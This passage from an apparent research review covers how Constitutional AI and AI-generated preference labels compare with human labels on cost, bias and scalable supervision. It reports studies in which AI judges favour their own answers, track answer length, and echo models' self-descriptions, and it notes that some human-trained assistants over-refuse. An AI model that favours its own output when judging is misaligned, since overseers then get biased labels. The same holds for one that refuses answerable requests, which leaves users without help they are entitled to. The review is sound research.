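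Both models used the same human helpfulness labels, so the public input added to the human data. The number of votes was close to the 44,000 human harmlessness labels that Constitutional AI had made unnecessary. Voting on a short statement is quicker than comparing two long answers, and developers can reuse the resulting principles. But a constitution with some claim to represent the public may require about as many human choices as the labels it replaces.

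The researchers did not ask how to resolve conflicts between principles and left that to the model. They write that making these trade-offs "will need much more human input and care". Anthropic added that the team might not have been able to do the training without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI.

### Principles from existing labels

Another approach starts with choices that people have already made. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same choices. Formally, they want the constitution c, with at most n principles, that gives the highest value of

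agreement( human labels, labels a model gives when it follows c )

A language model reads each pair of answers and the human's choice between them, then suggests principles that might explain the choice. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program keeps the principles that reproduce the most human choices.

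In the main test, the researchers extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. Four people had labelled each pair, so the 65 training pairs represent 260 human judgements. GPT-4o's choices already matched the majority's well without any principles, and adding the extracted principles did not improve the match. The researchers then reversed all the labels to see whether the method could recover a standard that the model did not already follow. The extracted principles raised agreement with the reversed labels from 27 to 66 per cent. Using 324 pairs instead of 65 did not help, as agreement reached 61 per cent.

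Findeis and colleagues also extracted principles for two individual users, from 9 and 12 labels, and for two groups of people from different regions, from 30 and 80 pairs. Each set of principles improved agreement with the labels it came from but did not work well for the other user or group. The researchers had too few labels to hold any back for testing, so the results don't show whether the principles would predict new choices by the same people.

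These numbers are far smaller than the tens of thousands of labels used in RLHF, but the tests measured how well a model could reproduce human choices, not how good an assistant it could train. With the reversed labels, the model still got about a third of the choices wrong. Findeis and colleagues say that a conventional reward model may be better when accuracy is critical.

The extracted principles also may not be the annotators' actual reasons, because several different lists may fit the same labels equally well. A list can pick up the annotators' bad habits. Some of the lists from the original, unreversed labels included a preference for wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably did not apply on purpose. If a developer used such a list without reviewing it, the labelling model would favour padded answers. Findeis and colleagues therefore advise users to compare the principles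 with their own values before using them. People still have to read the principles and decide which to keep, even though they no longer have to write them.

### What is lost without annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators may play. They may extend the designers' judgement by choosing as the designers would if they had time. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, in which case their choice counts because of who they are, much as a vote does, even if the designers disagree.

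Written principles can largely replace annotators whose job is to apply the designers' judgement, because the designers can write that judgement down themselves. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained by RLHF. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

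Developers who replace annotators with a model lose the annotators' questions. The people who labelled answers for InstructGPT could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Developers don't get such questions from a labelling model that only gives probabilities for two answers, although they could look at the pairs where it is least certain. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the problem to law, where judges clarify a rule by applying it to one case after another, and asks whether anyone can specify in advance how to decide truly new cases. If nobody can, designers will have to keep making decisions after they have written the constitution.

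Human labels are harder to replace when they serve as evidence. Coyne puts Anthropic's April 2022 work in this category, because the crowdworkers decided for themselves what counted as harmful and the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Constitutional AI therefore took this role away from people when it dropped the human harmlessness labels. A principle only specifies what the labelling model should look for, and Coyne points out that the evidence then comes from the model's pretraining.

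The model's judgement is good enough for clear cases, such as a request to hack into a neighbour's wifi. But whether a medicine's dose is correct may need an expert's check, and whether a word offends a community may depend on people who wrote little of the training data. Asking the same model again is less useful than asking another person, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes. The same model still judges even when a different principle is drawn each time. The "good for humanity" principle relies most on what the model has learned, because it contains so little of the designers' judgement.

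Authority depends on who made the choice, so the wording of a constitution cannot replace it. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the designers agree to accept their decisions. Anthropic did not choose its 2022 crowdworkers to represent the public, so replacing their labels removed little or no authority. Authority becomes important when an assistant handles political controversies, where Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the community.

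Collective Constitutional AI gives the public some of the designers' authority by letting people vote on the principles instead of the answers. The labelling model then applies the public's judgement rather than the designers'. But the researchers still decided which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to merge similar ideas. Paid raters from Surge AI, not the participants who had voted, compared the finished models, so the project did not establish whether the model applied the principles as the public had meant them.

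## How much money do AI labels save, and do more of them keep helping?

A label from a model costs a small fraction of one from a person. The percentage saved on a whole dataset is smaller, because people still provide some of the labels. The value of cheap labels also depends on whether they keep improving an assistant as a developer buys more of them.

### What one label costs

In their 2023 comparison of human and AI labels, Lee and colleagues made an early estimate that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label about $0.06. Each label covered a Reddit post and two summaries of it, which averaged 304 words in total. They based the human price on Google Cloud's annotation service, which then charged about 11 cents to classify 50 words. For the AI price, they used OpenAI's GPT-4 rates, although PaLM 2 produced the labels in their experiments. The model judged each pair of summaries twice,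 once in each order, and each time the prompt took 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's written reasoning took 61.

Lee and colleagues left out the cost of training annotators, of hiring experts instead of crowdworkers, and of setting up the labelling model. Their price for an AI label also counts only one reading of the prompt, but the model read it twice, once to write its reasoning and once to choose. If a provider charged for both readings, an AI label would cost about $0.11, or a sixth of the price of a human label rather than an eleventh.

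Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* gives rounder figures for 2026. A human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. Lambert does not break these figures down, so they mainly show orders of magnitude.

Banerjee and colleagues worked out their prices in more detail in November 2026. They based the human price on Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, which spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers. They divided that by the number of records to get roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each, and used the lower figure. For the AI price, they counted the tokens their models had used and applied the July 2026 rates of Groq, a company that hosts open models. A pair of answers with its label cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation.

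Those AI prices include writing the conversations and both answers, but judging the answers made up nearly all of the cost. For the whole helpfulness dataset, writing cost $15.56 and judging cost $1,052.67, because the labelling model voted 32 times on each pair.

| Estimate | Human label | AI label | Human price as a multiple of AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | about 11 |
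| Lambert, 2026 | $1 or more | under $0.01 | over 100 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | about 127 |
| The same, summarisation | $1.30 | $0.0194 | about 67 |

AI prices have fallen further than the table shows. Both detailed estimates cover summaries of Reddit-style posts, but Lee and colleagues paid for two judgements per label and Banerjee and colleagues paid for 32. The price of a single judgement fell from nearly 3 cents to about 0.06 cents, a factor of almost 50. Part of the drop comes from using a smaller open model instead of GPT-4.

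The $1.30 price for a human label is the least certain number here. The records from the red-teaming project were whole conversations, and the crowdworker chose between two answers at every turn. Bai and colleagues wrote in April 2022 that a conversation typically contained about four comparisons. At that rate, each choice would have cost closer to 40 cents, including the time spent writing the message before it. But the $60,000 was a minimum that covered only the workers' pay, and experts cost far more than crowdworkers.

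### The bill for the 2022 labels

The original Constitutional AI experiment trained its preference model on 135,296 human helpfulness labels and 182,831 AI harmlessness labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness prices, these labels would cost about $413,600 if people supplied them all. Using AI for the harmlessness labels would cut the total by 57 per cent, to about $177,700. Each AI label would cost over 99 per cent less than the human label it replaces, but the human helpfulness labels alone would still cost about $175,900.

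This assumes that RLHF would have needed as many harmlessness labels as the labelling model produced. Anthropic collected only about 44,000 from people for its earlier RLHF assistant, and using that number reduces the saving to 24 per cent.

| Human harmlessness labels under RLHF | All labels from people | AI labels for harmlessness | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182,831, as many as the model gave | $413,600 | $177,700 | 57% |
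| 44,000, as many as Anthropic had collected | $233,100 | $177,700 | 24% |

Neither percentage depends much on the doubtful price of a human label, because AI labels are so cheap that the share of money saved is almost the same as the share of human labels removed. At 40 cents per human label, the savings would be 56 and 22 per cent. Making the AI labels free would save less than $1,900 more, whereas also replacing the helpfulness labels would save about $174,500.

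The $1.30 also pays for writing the message that leads to a choice, and Constitutional AI still used 42,496 red-team prompts written by people. Commissioning that many at the full rate would cost about $55,200, nearly all of the $55,300 saved in the second row of the table. But some of the $1.30 pays for reading and choosing, so the prompts alone would cost less, and the real saving would lie between nothing and 24 per cent. Developers can avoid this cost by reusing published prompts.

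The saving is clearer when a developer changes the definition of harm but keeps the prompts and helpfulness labels. Collecting another 44,000 human labels would cost about $57,200. Relabelling all 182,831 pairs with a model would cost under $1,900, or 97 per cent less. At that price, a team can afford to try several wordings of a principle and train a preference model on each.

These sums apply 2026 prices to 2022 quantities, so they show what repeating the labelling would cost, not what Anthropic paid. They leave out computing time for training, researchers' salaries, and the 18,409 human comparisons used for testing. Those comparisons would add about $23,900 under either method.

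### Human and synthetic data at the same budget

AI labels are so cheap that a developer can get far more of them for the same money. Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, which leaves out this advantage. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared equal budgets when they trained their three models, Olmo, Llama and Qwen, for helpfulness and summarisation.

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations, posts and answers, using a random persona for each to add variety. Qwen-3-32B then chose the better of two answers by majority vote. The researchers tested human and synthetic data at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000.

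| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The win rate is the share of 2,048 test prompts for which the automatic judge preferred the trained model's answer to the reference answer. The researchers trained each model twice on different samples of the data, and the curves had the same shape both times.

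On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo's fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at the $1,000 budget. Training on up to 769 human pairs from HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, hardly improved the models. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

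Banerjee and colleagues didn't test any budget for human helpfulness data between $1,000 and $13,000, so the budget at which human data overtook synthetic data for Llama and Qwen could be anywhere in that range.

On summarisation, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first $100 spent, and human data did not catch up at any budget. Qwen's win rate fell from 41 per cent to 20 per cent after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, costing $7,800, to recover. It reached 52 per cent with 10,000 pairs and 53 per cent with 12,000, still below what synthetic data had achieved for a few hundred dollars. The researchers suggest that a little training damaged a skill the model already had, before there was enough data to improve it.

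Mixing human and synthetic data did not help either. In almost every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources. The researchers spent 1 to 5 per cent of a $13,000 budget on synthetic data and the rest on human data. Even 1 per cent of the budget bought more synthetic helpfulness pairs than the other 99 per cent bought human ones. With these mixtures, Llama's summaries won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, against 59 per cent with human data alone and 72 per cent with the best synthetic dataset.

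The study compares whole datasets, not just labels, and it relies on an automatic judge. The model that labels the training data and the model that judges the results may share biases, which would favour synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against two co-authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78 and 66 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. On this small sample, the judge was therefore about as reliable as another person.

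The judge was not simply rewarding longer answers, since models trained on synthetic helpfulness data averaged 82 tokens per answer and those trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 288. The ranking also held when the researchers varied the price of a human label from $1.00 to $1.60. Even at 40 cents a label, the 10,000 pairs in the largest human dataset would cost $4,000, about ten times the spending at which synthetic data levelled off.

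All the models were small, and the researchers note that performance might plateau higher with a stronger generator. The labelling model followed no constitution, and neither task was harmlessness. The study is good evidence that cheap data helps a small model improve quickly at first on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't show where the gains from harmlessness labels guided by principles would level off.

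### Why more AI labels can stop helping

A simple formula from statistics shows how cheap labels can win at first and then stop improving. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer a short refusal to a long one, and estimates it by averaging n labels. If the labels' random errors are independent, the expected squared error of that estimate is

error = bias² + noise² / n

Bias is how far the labels are off on average, and noise is the standard deviation of a single label, which measures how much it varies at random. Adding more labels shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, because n does not appear in it.

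Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. There is good evidence that human labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues reported in April 2022 that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, accordingly treats each human choice as a noisy observation of a hidden reward. AI labels are more consistent. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, the labelling model voted 32 times on each pair, and on average 92 per cent of its votes agreed with the majority. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can make the same mistake on every vote.

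As an illustration, let the AI labels have a bias of 0.01 and a noise of 0.3, and let the human labels have no bias and a noise of 0.5. The value 0.5 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label when opinion is evenly split. The other values are invented. With a budget of B dollars, a developer can buy B / 0.0102 AI labels or B / 1.30 human ones, which gives

AI error = 0.01² + 0.3² × 0.0102 / B

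human error = 0.5² × 1.30 / B

| Budget | AI error, in ten-thousandths | Human error, in ten-thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.92 | 325 |
| $100 | 1.09 | 32.5 |
| $1,000 | 1.01 | 3.25 |
| $3,240 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $13,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The AI labels come close to their lowest possible error within $100, and spending more on them achieves almost nothing. Human labels start out far worse, catch up at about $3,240 and keep improving. Setting the two errors equal gives the budget at which they cross:

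crossing budget = (human price × human noise² − AI price × AI noise²) / AI bias²

The price of AI labels hardly affects the budget above which human labels are the better purchase. If AI labels were free, that threshold would rise only from $3,240 to $3,250. Bias in the AI labels matters far more. Doubling it to 0.02 lowers the threshold to about $810, and halving it to 0.005 raises it to nearly $13,000. A better labelling model or a better-worded principle could therefore make AI labels the better purchase over a much wider range of budgets. The price of human labels matters too. If they were 40 cents each, the threshold would be about $990.

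Lee and colleagues found a small example of the same limit, in which extra judgements from one model added little. They had PaLM 2 reason about each pair of summaries several times and averaged its judgements. Averaging 16 judgements instead of 4 changed the agreement with human labels by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Either way, agreement was lower than when the model reasoned once without random sampling.

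The assumption that human labels have no bias is too favourable to them. Crowdworkers in the April 2022 project often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, and more labels from the same workers would have led the preference model to score such answers even higher. Anthropic's early harmlessness labels consistently favoured evasive answers, another bias that a larger dataset would not remove. If human labels are further from the developer's standard than AI labels are, they will never overtake AI labels, however large the budget. This could explain the summarisation results, where the human data dated from 2020 and the judge followed newer, stricter instructions. The budget of $13,000 may also have been too small.

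Human labels also bring diminishing returns. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of preference models rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of human labels. Doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 would therefore help about as much as doubling them from 50,000 to 100,000, and cost a fifth as much.

The formula cannot explain everything in Banerjee and colleagues' results. It describes an estimate of one number, whereas a preference model learns thousands of tendencies at once. It also implies that extra labels never do harm, yet Olmo became less helpful with the largest synthetic dataset, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that examples from a single small generator add less and less new information, and that continued training on them can eventually damage the model. If so,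 better labels alone would not remove the limit, because it comes partly from the generated answers.

### Sending the hard cases to people

If AI labels are mostly right but wrong in systematic ways, human labellers are most useful on the pairs the AI gets wrong. It is hard to find those pairs without paying people to check every pair.

*RLTHF* needed human labels for only 6 to 7 per cent of pairs. To choose those pairs, it trains a reward model on the AI labels and then scores the same pairs with it. Where the AI labels follow a clear pattern, the reward model learns the pattern and scores the answer labelled better well above the other. Where a label contradicts the pattern, the answer labelled better gets a low score, sometimes lower than the other answer's. A program ranks all the pairs by the gap between the two scores. It reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly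 and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.

The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The training set leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between. The cycle repeats, with fresh human labels each time.

Most of the gain came from choosing well which pairs people labelled. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a human label on a chosen pair raised the reward model's accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a random pair, and on summaries about 5 times as much. In another test on the dialogue data, accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent over five rounds without human labels, while five rounds with them raised it to almost 88 per cent. Extra rounds of training on AI labels could not correct the errors in those labels.

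The gains carried over to finished assistants, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, judged them. The researchers used each set of labels to train a 3-billion-parameter model, then compared each trained model with the same model before preference training.

| Labels used for training | Dialogue, win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
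| AI labels plus human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The figure of 6 to 7 per cent is too optimistic, however, because nobody labelled anything for the experiment. The researchers trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, then reversed the labels that differed from its predictions, which were 25 per cent of the dialogue labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. They used the resulting labels in place of new human annotations, so the experiment still required the complete set of human labels. The new labels also follow a pattern that one reward model has already learned, so another should predict them more easily than the choices of real people. The researchers argue that the original datasets contain many mistakes, and that annotators with fewer pairs to label would make fewer of them. That is plausible, but they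 did not test it with annotators.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, needed a larger human share for a harder task. They wanted to predict the preferences of many different individuals, each described by a profile, and a model that predicts most people well may predict some badly. For each comparison, a small labelling model gives a probability p that the person would prefer the first answer. Three stronger models also give probabilities, and their average μ stands in for the truth. The expected error of the small model's label is then

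expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model is 90 per cent sure of the first answer and the stronger models agree, the expected error is 0.09. If the stronger models give that answer a probability of only 30 per cent, the expected error rises to 0.57. When the small model is split 50–50, the expected error is 0.25 regardless of the stronger models' probabilities. The method therefore gives confident labels that other models dispute a higher priority for checking than uncertain labels. It can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels capture poorly, or to a group that matters most for the product.

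When 20 per cent of comparisons, chosen using both kinds of extra weight, had true labels, the trained models closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The people were simulated, and the "true" labels came from an existing synthetic dataset. The study measured how well a model predicted the simulated people's choices, not whether it could write answers they would like.

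The largest project of this kind uses human labels to guide the labelling model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with public collections of preference pairs and built the reward models that *Rufus-Air* later used. In eight rounds, annotators carefully checked some of the pairs, and the researchers tested the current reward model against those verified labels.

Whenever the reward model got a human-verified pair wrong, a program looked for up to eight similar pairs that nobody had checked. If the reward model was right, the program fetched fewer pairs the higher the model's confidence was, for example four at 60 per cent and one at 90 per cent. Several language models then labelled these pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. One human judgement could therefore influence many AI labels in the areas where the reward model was weak.

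These rounds produced about a million pairs. A second stage extended the dataset to 26 million without further human checking, so people verified at most about 4 per cent of the final data. The best resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed all earlier open ones on seven tests. Liu and colleagues found that the human labels, the examples in the prompts and the strict checking procedure all contributed to this.

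| Method | Share of pairs with human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *RLTHF* | 6% for dialogue, 7% for summaries | Win rates above those for human labels on every pair |
| Ding and colleagues | 20% | 75 to 86% of the gap closed |
| Liu and colleagues | At most about 4% | Best open reward model at the time |

At $1.30 per label, checking 6 per cent of the 161,000 pairs in the dialogue dataset would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,300 for labelling all of them. But hard cases are likely to cost more than average. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had to check facts with a search engine and test code by running it, and a difficult medical or legal question may need an expert. If the 6 per cent were hard cases that cost $10 each to label, the human labelling would cost about $96,600, nearly half the cost of having crowdworkers label every pair.

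## What does "scalable" mean here, and what does each meaning rest on?

Writers who call Constitutional AI scalable may mean any of four things. Each rests on a different assumption, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| "Scalable" can mean that | This depends on |
|---|---|
| Developers can multiply labels cheaply | Extra labels continuing to improve the assistant |
| Developers can change the objective without collecting new labels | The labelling model applying the new wording as intended |
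| Labels get better as models improve | Skill at judging growing with general ability, and systematic errors shrinking |
| Models can supervise work that people cannot judge | The supervising model keeping pace with the model it supervises, and staying aligned with what people intend |

Anthropic has made more than one of these claims. Its April 2023 memo was mainly about the first, and the concern in *Claude's Constitution* about answers too complex for crowdworkers points to the fourth.

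### Multiplying labels cheaply

The evidence on price is the strongest of the four. A model's label costs roughly a hundredth as much as a crowdworker's, though in tests on small models most of the benefit came from the first few hundred dollars spent. The price gap is likely to widen. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that human labour costs stay roughly constant while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling.

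A further cut in the price of preference labels changes little for a developer whose gains have already levelled off. It matters more to people who could not afford labels at all, and Lambert credits AI feedback with making RLHF experiments accessible to them.

### Changing the objective without new labels

Developers often find out what they want only after seeing what their labels reward. For example, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators for OpenAI who ranked answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

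Under RLHF, fixing this takes new instructions and a new round of human comparisons. With Constitutional AI, the team adds a clause to the comparison principles, and the labelling model relabels all the existing pairs in a single run. Training the preference model and the assistant then takes as long as under RLHF.

In the 2022 design, the program draws one of sixteen principles for each comparison, so a clause added to a single principle would affect only about 6 per cent of the labels. A team that wants a new rule to apply to every comparison has to add it to all sixteen.

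Relabelling also works only if the old pairs contain the difference the team cares about. If both answers in a pair give the US number, no wording of the principle can make the label favour a better answer. The team then needs new answers, which a model can write once the revision principles have changed too. Mu and colleagues had a model write answers to set specifications for this reason. For a request the assistant should refuse, they might ask for one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one answer with the forbidden content.

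Their method is a relative of Constitutional AI with much narrower instructions. They argue that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much discretion over what counts as harm. They therefore broke their safety policy into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it criticises the user. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities go straight into the reward:

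total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here r is the score from an ordinary preference model trained on human helpfulness labels. Most of the φ terms are the grader's probabilities for single statements, and the rest combine several statements into classes such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". The researchers fit the weights w using the answers written to order, whose correct ranking they already know. When the policy changes, they rewrite the statements or the ranking rules and refit the weights. The preference model can stay the same, but the assistant has to go through reinforcement learning again.

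The assistant trained with rules scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for an assistant trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained for helpfulness alone. The assistant trained on human labels was about as safe as the rule-trained one, but it refused more requests that it should have answered. The rule-based method still needed human work. Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions, and people must agree on a detailed policy before the method can be used.

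These results show that written rules can produce the intended behaviour, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much sooner a team gets there by using them. Bai and colleagues list shorter iteration time among their motives but give no figure for it. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's RLHF work of April 2022, in which the team retrained its models on fresh crowdworker labels about once a week. An established labelling operation can therefore deliver new labels within days, at least while its instructions stay the same. Relabelling with a model is surely faster, but how much faster is a guess, and people still have to check the assistant's behaviour after each change.

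Faster changes would also allow experiments that are impractical with human labels. Bai and colleagues suggest generating labels for dozens of separate traits, training a preference model on each set, and studying which traits rise and fall together. They also expect developers could use principles to change a model's tone, writing style or persona.

### Better models as better judges

A developer can replace the labelling model with a stronger one, whereas a crowdworker's skill at comparing answers stays much the same from year to year. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether stronger models judge better, using pairs of answers that researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first 221 pairs came from an earlier Anthropic paper. Models could already pick the better answer in well over 90 per cent of them, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about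 subtle kinds of harm. In some of these, an evasive answer ranked below one that was harmless and helpful.

The combined test of 438 pairs compared a preference model trained on human labels with a language model not trained on harmlessness labels. The preference model counted as correct when it gave the better answer the higher score, while the language model answered a multiple-choice question about each pair.

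Accuracy rose with the size of the language model. Asking the model to reason step by step before choosing improved accuracy significantly more for the larger models, and averaging its probabilities over five samples of reasoning improved it slightly further. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, language models that reasoned first were nearly as accurate as the preference models, so Bai and colleagues expected larger language models to match them.

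The extrapolation was reasonable but had little evidence behind it. With 438 pairs, a score near 80 per cent has a margin of error of almost 4 points. The test may also have disadvantaged the preference models, because human harmlessness labels at the time favoured evasive answers, while some of the new pairs penalised them. Anthropic's researchers had ranked the pairs, so a high score meant agreement with a small group of people who shared an employer and a view of what an assistant should be.

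Lee and colleagues later found the same trend with size when they had three versions of PaLM 2 compare summaries. The largest agreed with the human labels 78.0 per cent of the time, the middle one 73.8 per cent and the smallest 62.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The smaller models did worse partly because they were more easily swayed by the order of the two summaries. Two human annotators agree on this kind of data 73 to 77 per cent of the time, so the largest model looks as good as a person. This comparison is probably a little generous to the model, because Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs for which the annotator had reported high confidence.

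The four grading models that Mu and colleagues tried differed even more. From smallest to largest, they judged 43.8, 68.1, 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the true-or-false statements correctly, so the smallest did worse than a coin toss. The researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same 518 answers they used for this test, so the largest model would probably score somewhat lower on new answers.

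According to Lambert, models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were not reliable enough to supervise training data, and GPT-4 was the first dependable judge. That fits the direction of the 2022 forecast, though developers have changed much more than model size since then.

Better labels do not translate directly into a better assistant. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's in 68 per cent of comparisons when the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the training data, and in 71 per cent when the largest did. The smallest model's agreement with human labels was 15 points lower, but the 3-point difference in preference was not statistically significant. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, similarly finds that a high score is necessary for good RLHF training but does not guarantee it.

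### What current models still get wrong

Models may not get steadily better at judging as their general ability improves. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models did not consistently match human raters better than older ones on three software tasks: rating summaries of code, the messages that programmers attach to their changes, and the readability of code. It compared Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the best judges from the original studies, which were two versions of GPT-4 and Mistral Large. Stronger models have appeared since, but the three newer ones were well ahead of GPT-4 at most other work.

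Part of the explanation may be that people disagree about such ratings, which limits how closely even a better judge can agree with them. All six raters gave the same score for describing the change on only 8.5 per cent of programmers' messages, and for explaining the reason on 21 per cent. On nearly half the messages, their scores were at least 2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

Researchers usually handle disagreement between raters by combining their ratings into one label, often the median, which can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 matches the median, although no two people agree. The judge would seem more reliable than a human rater, even though it has only given a middling score.

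He and colleagues therefore held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. Against this fairer baseline, the best judge from each original study did worse overall than a human rater. On the code summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4 had seemed better than people at judging whether the content was adequate. A human rater put in GPT-4's place showed the same apparent advantage, so the advantage came from how the researchers had selected and combined the ratings.

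Medicine is a harder test because the right answer depends on expertise that most annotators lack. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had leading models repeat comparisons made by clinical specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best but ranked the rest differently. The study compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau averaged −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers notably highly, and a panel of several models reached only −0.067. The models also reported larger differences between answers than the specialists did, which would matter for soft labels.

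A model that ranks its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two by having several judges rank the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

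bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the bias is +2. The answer's quality cancels out because everyone is ranking the same text.

All eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers the others ranked low. The bias averaged 1.22 places out of eight, but fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 in longer conversations with simulated patients. Revealing which model wrote each answer weakened the bias slightly, so the models were not simply favouring their own names. The bias appeared with and without a list of written criteria, which suggests that a constitution would not remove it. The method cannot show whose ranking is closer to a physician's, since the seven other judges may share mistakes.

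Self-preference of this kind was less likely to affect the 2022 experiment, because the same assistant had written both answers in every pair. It matters more when a model chooses between its own answer and another model's, as GPT-4 did in some of Sharma and colleagues' experiments. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which models favoured others from the same family or with similar behaviour, and links this preference to how predictable a judge finds a text. So even when both answers have the same author, a labelling model could favour the one worded more like its own writing.

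Using several AI judges does not solve the problem if they share a bias, because their agreement can reflect that bias rather than a correct judgement. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges and people rated how verbose the same answers were. The AI judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for people, who evidently considered whether the length was needed. The AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same answers did not.

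The claim that AI labels improve as models improve therefore holds well for the step from the small models of 2022 to GPT-4, and for questions as narrow as whether an answer contains an apology. It is much less certain for contested or expert judgements, where newer models do not clearly agree more with human raters.

### Supervising work that people cannot judge

The most ambitious meaning concerns tasks that models do better than people. Bai and colleagues give this as one reason for "scaling supervision", their term for using AI to help people supervise AI with less, but better, human input. They say the supervisor's ability must grow in proportion to that of the model it supervises, and the supervisor must remain aligned with people's goals and constraints.

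Lee and colleagues succeeded with a labelling model no larger than the summariser, which gives some reason for optimism about labelling models' ability. But the mathematics checker that Zhang and colleagues trained on a model's labels usually missed the first mistake, even in problems that people could check.

The 2022 experiment did not test either condition on tasks that people cannot judge. Its principles dealt with insults, crime and dangerous advice, and crowdworkers could tell whether an answer about breaking into a neighbour's wifi was harmful. Researchers also felt able to rank the 438 pairs.

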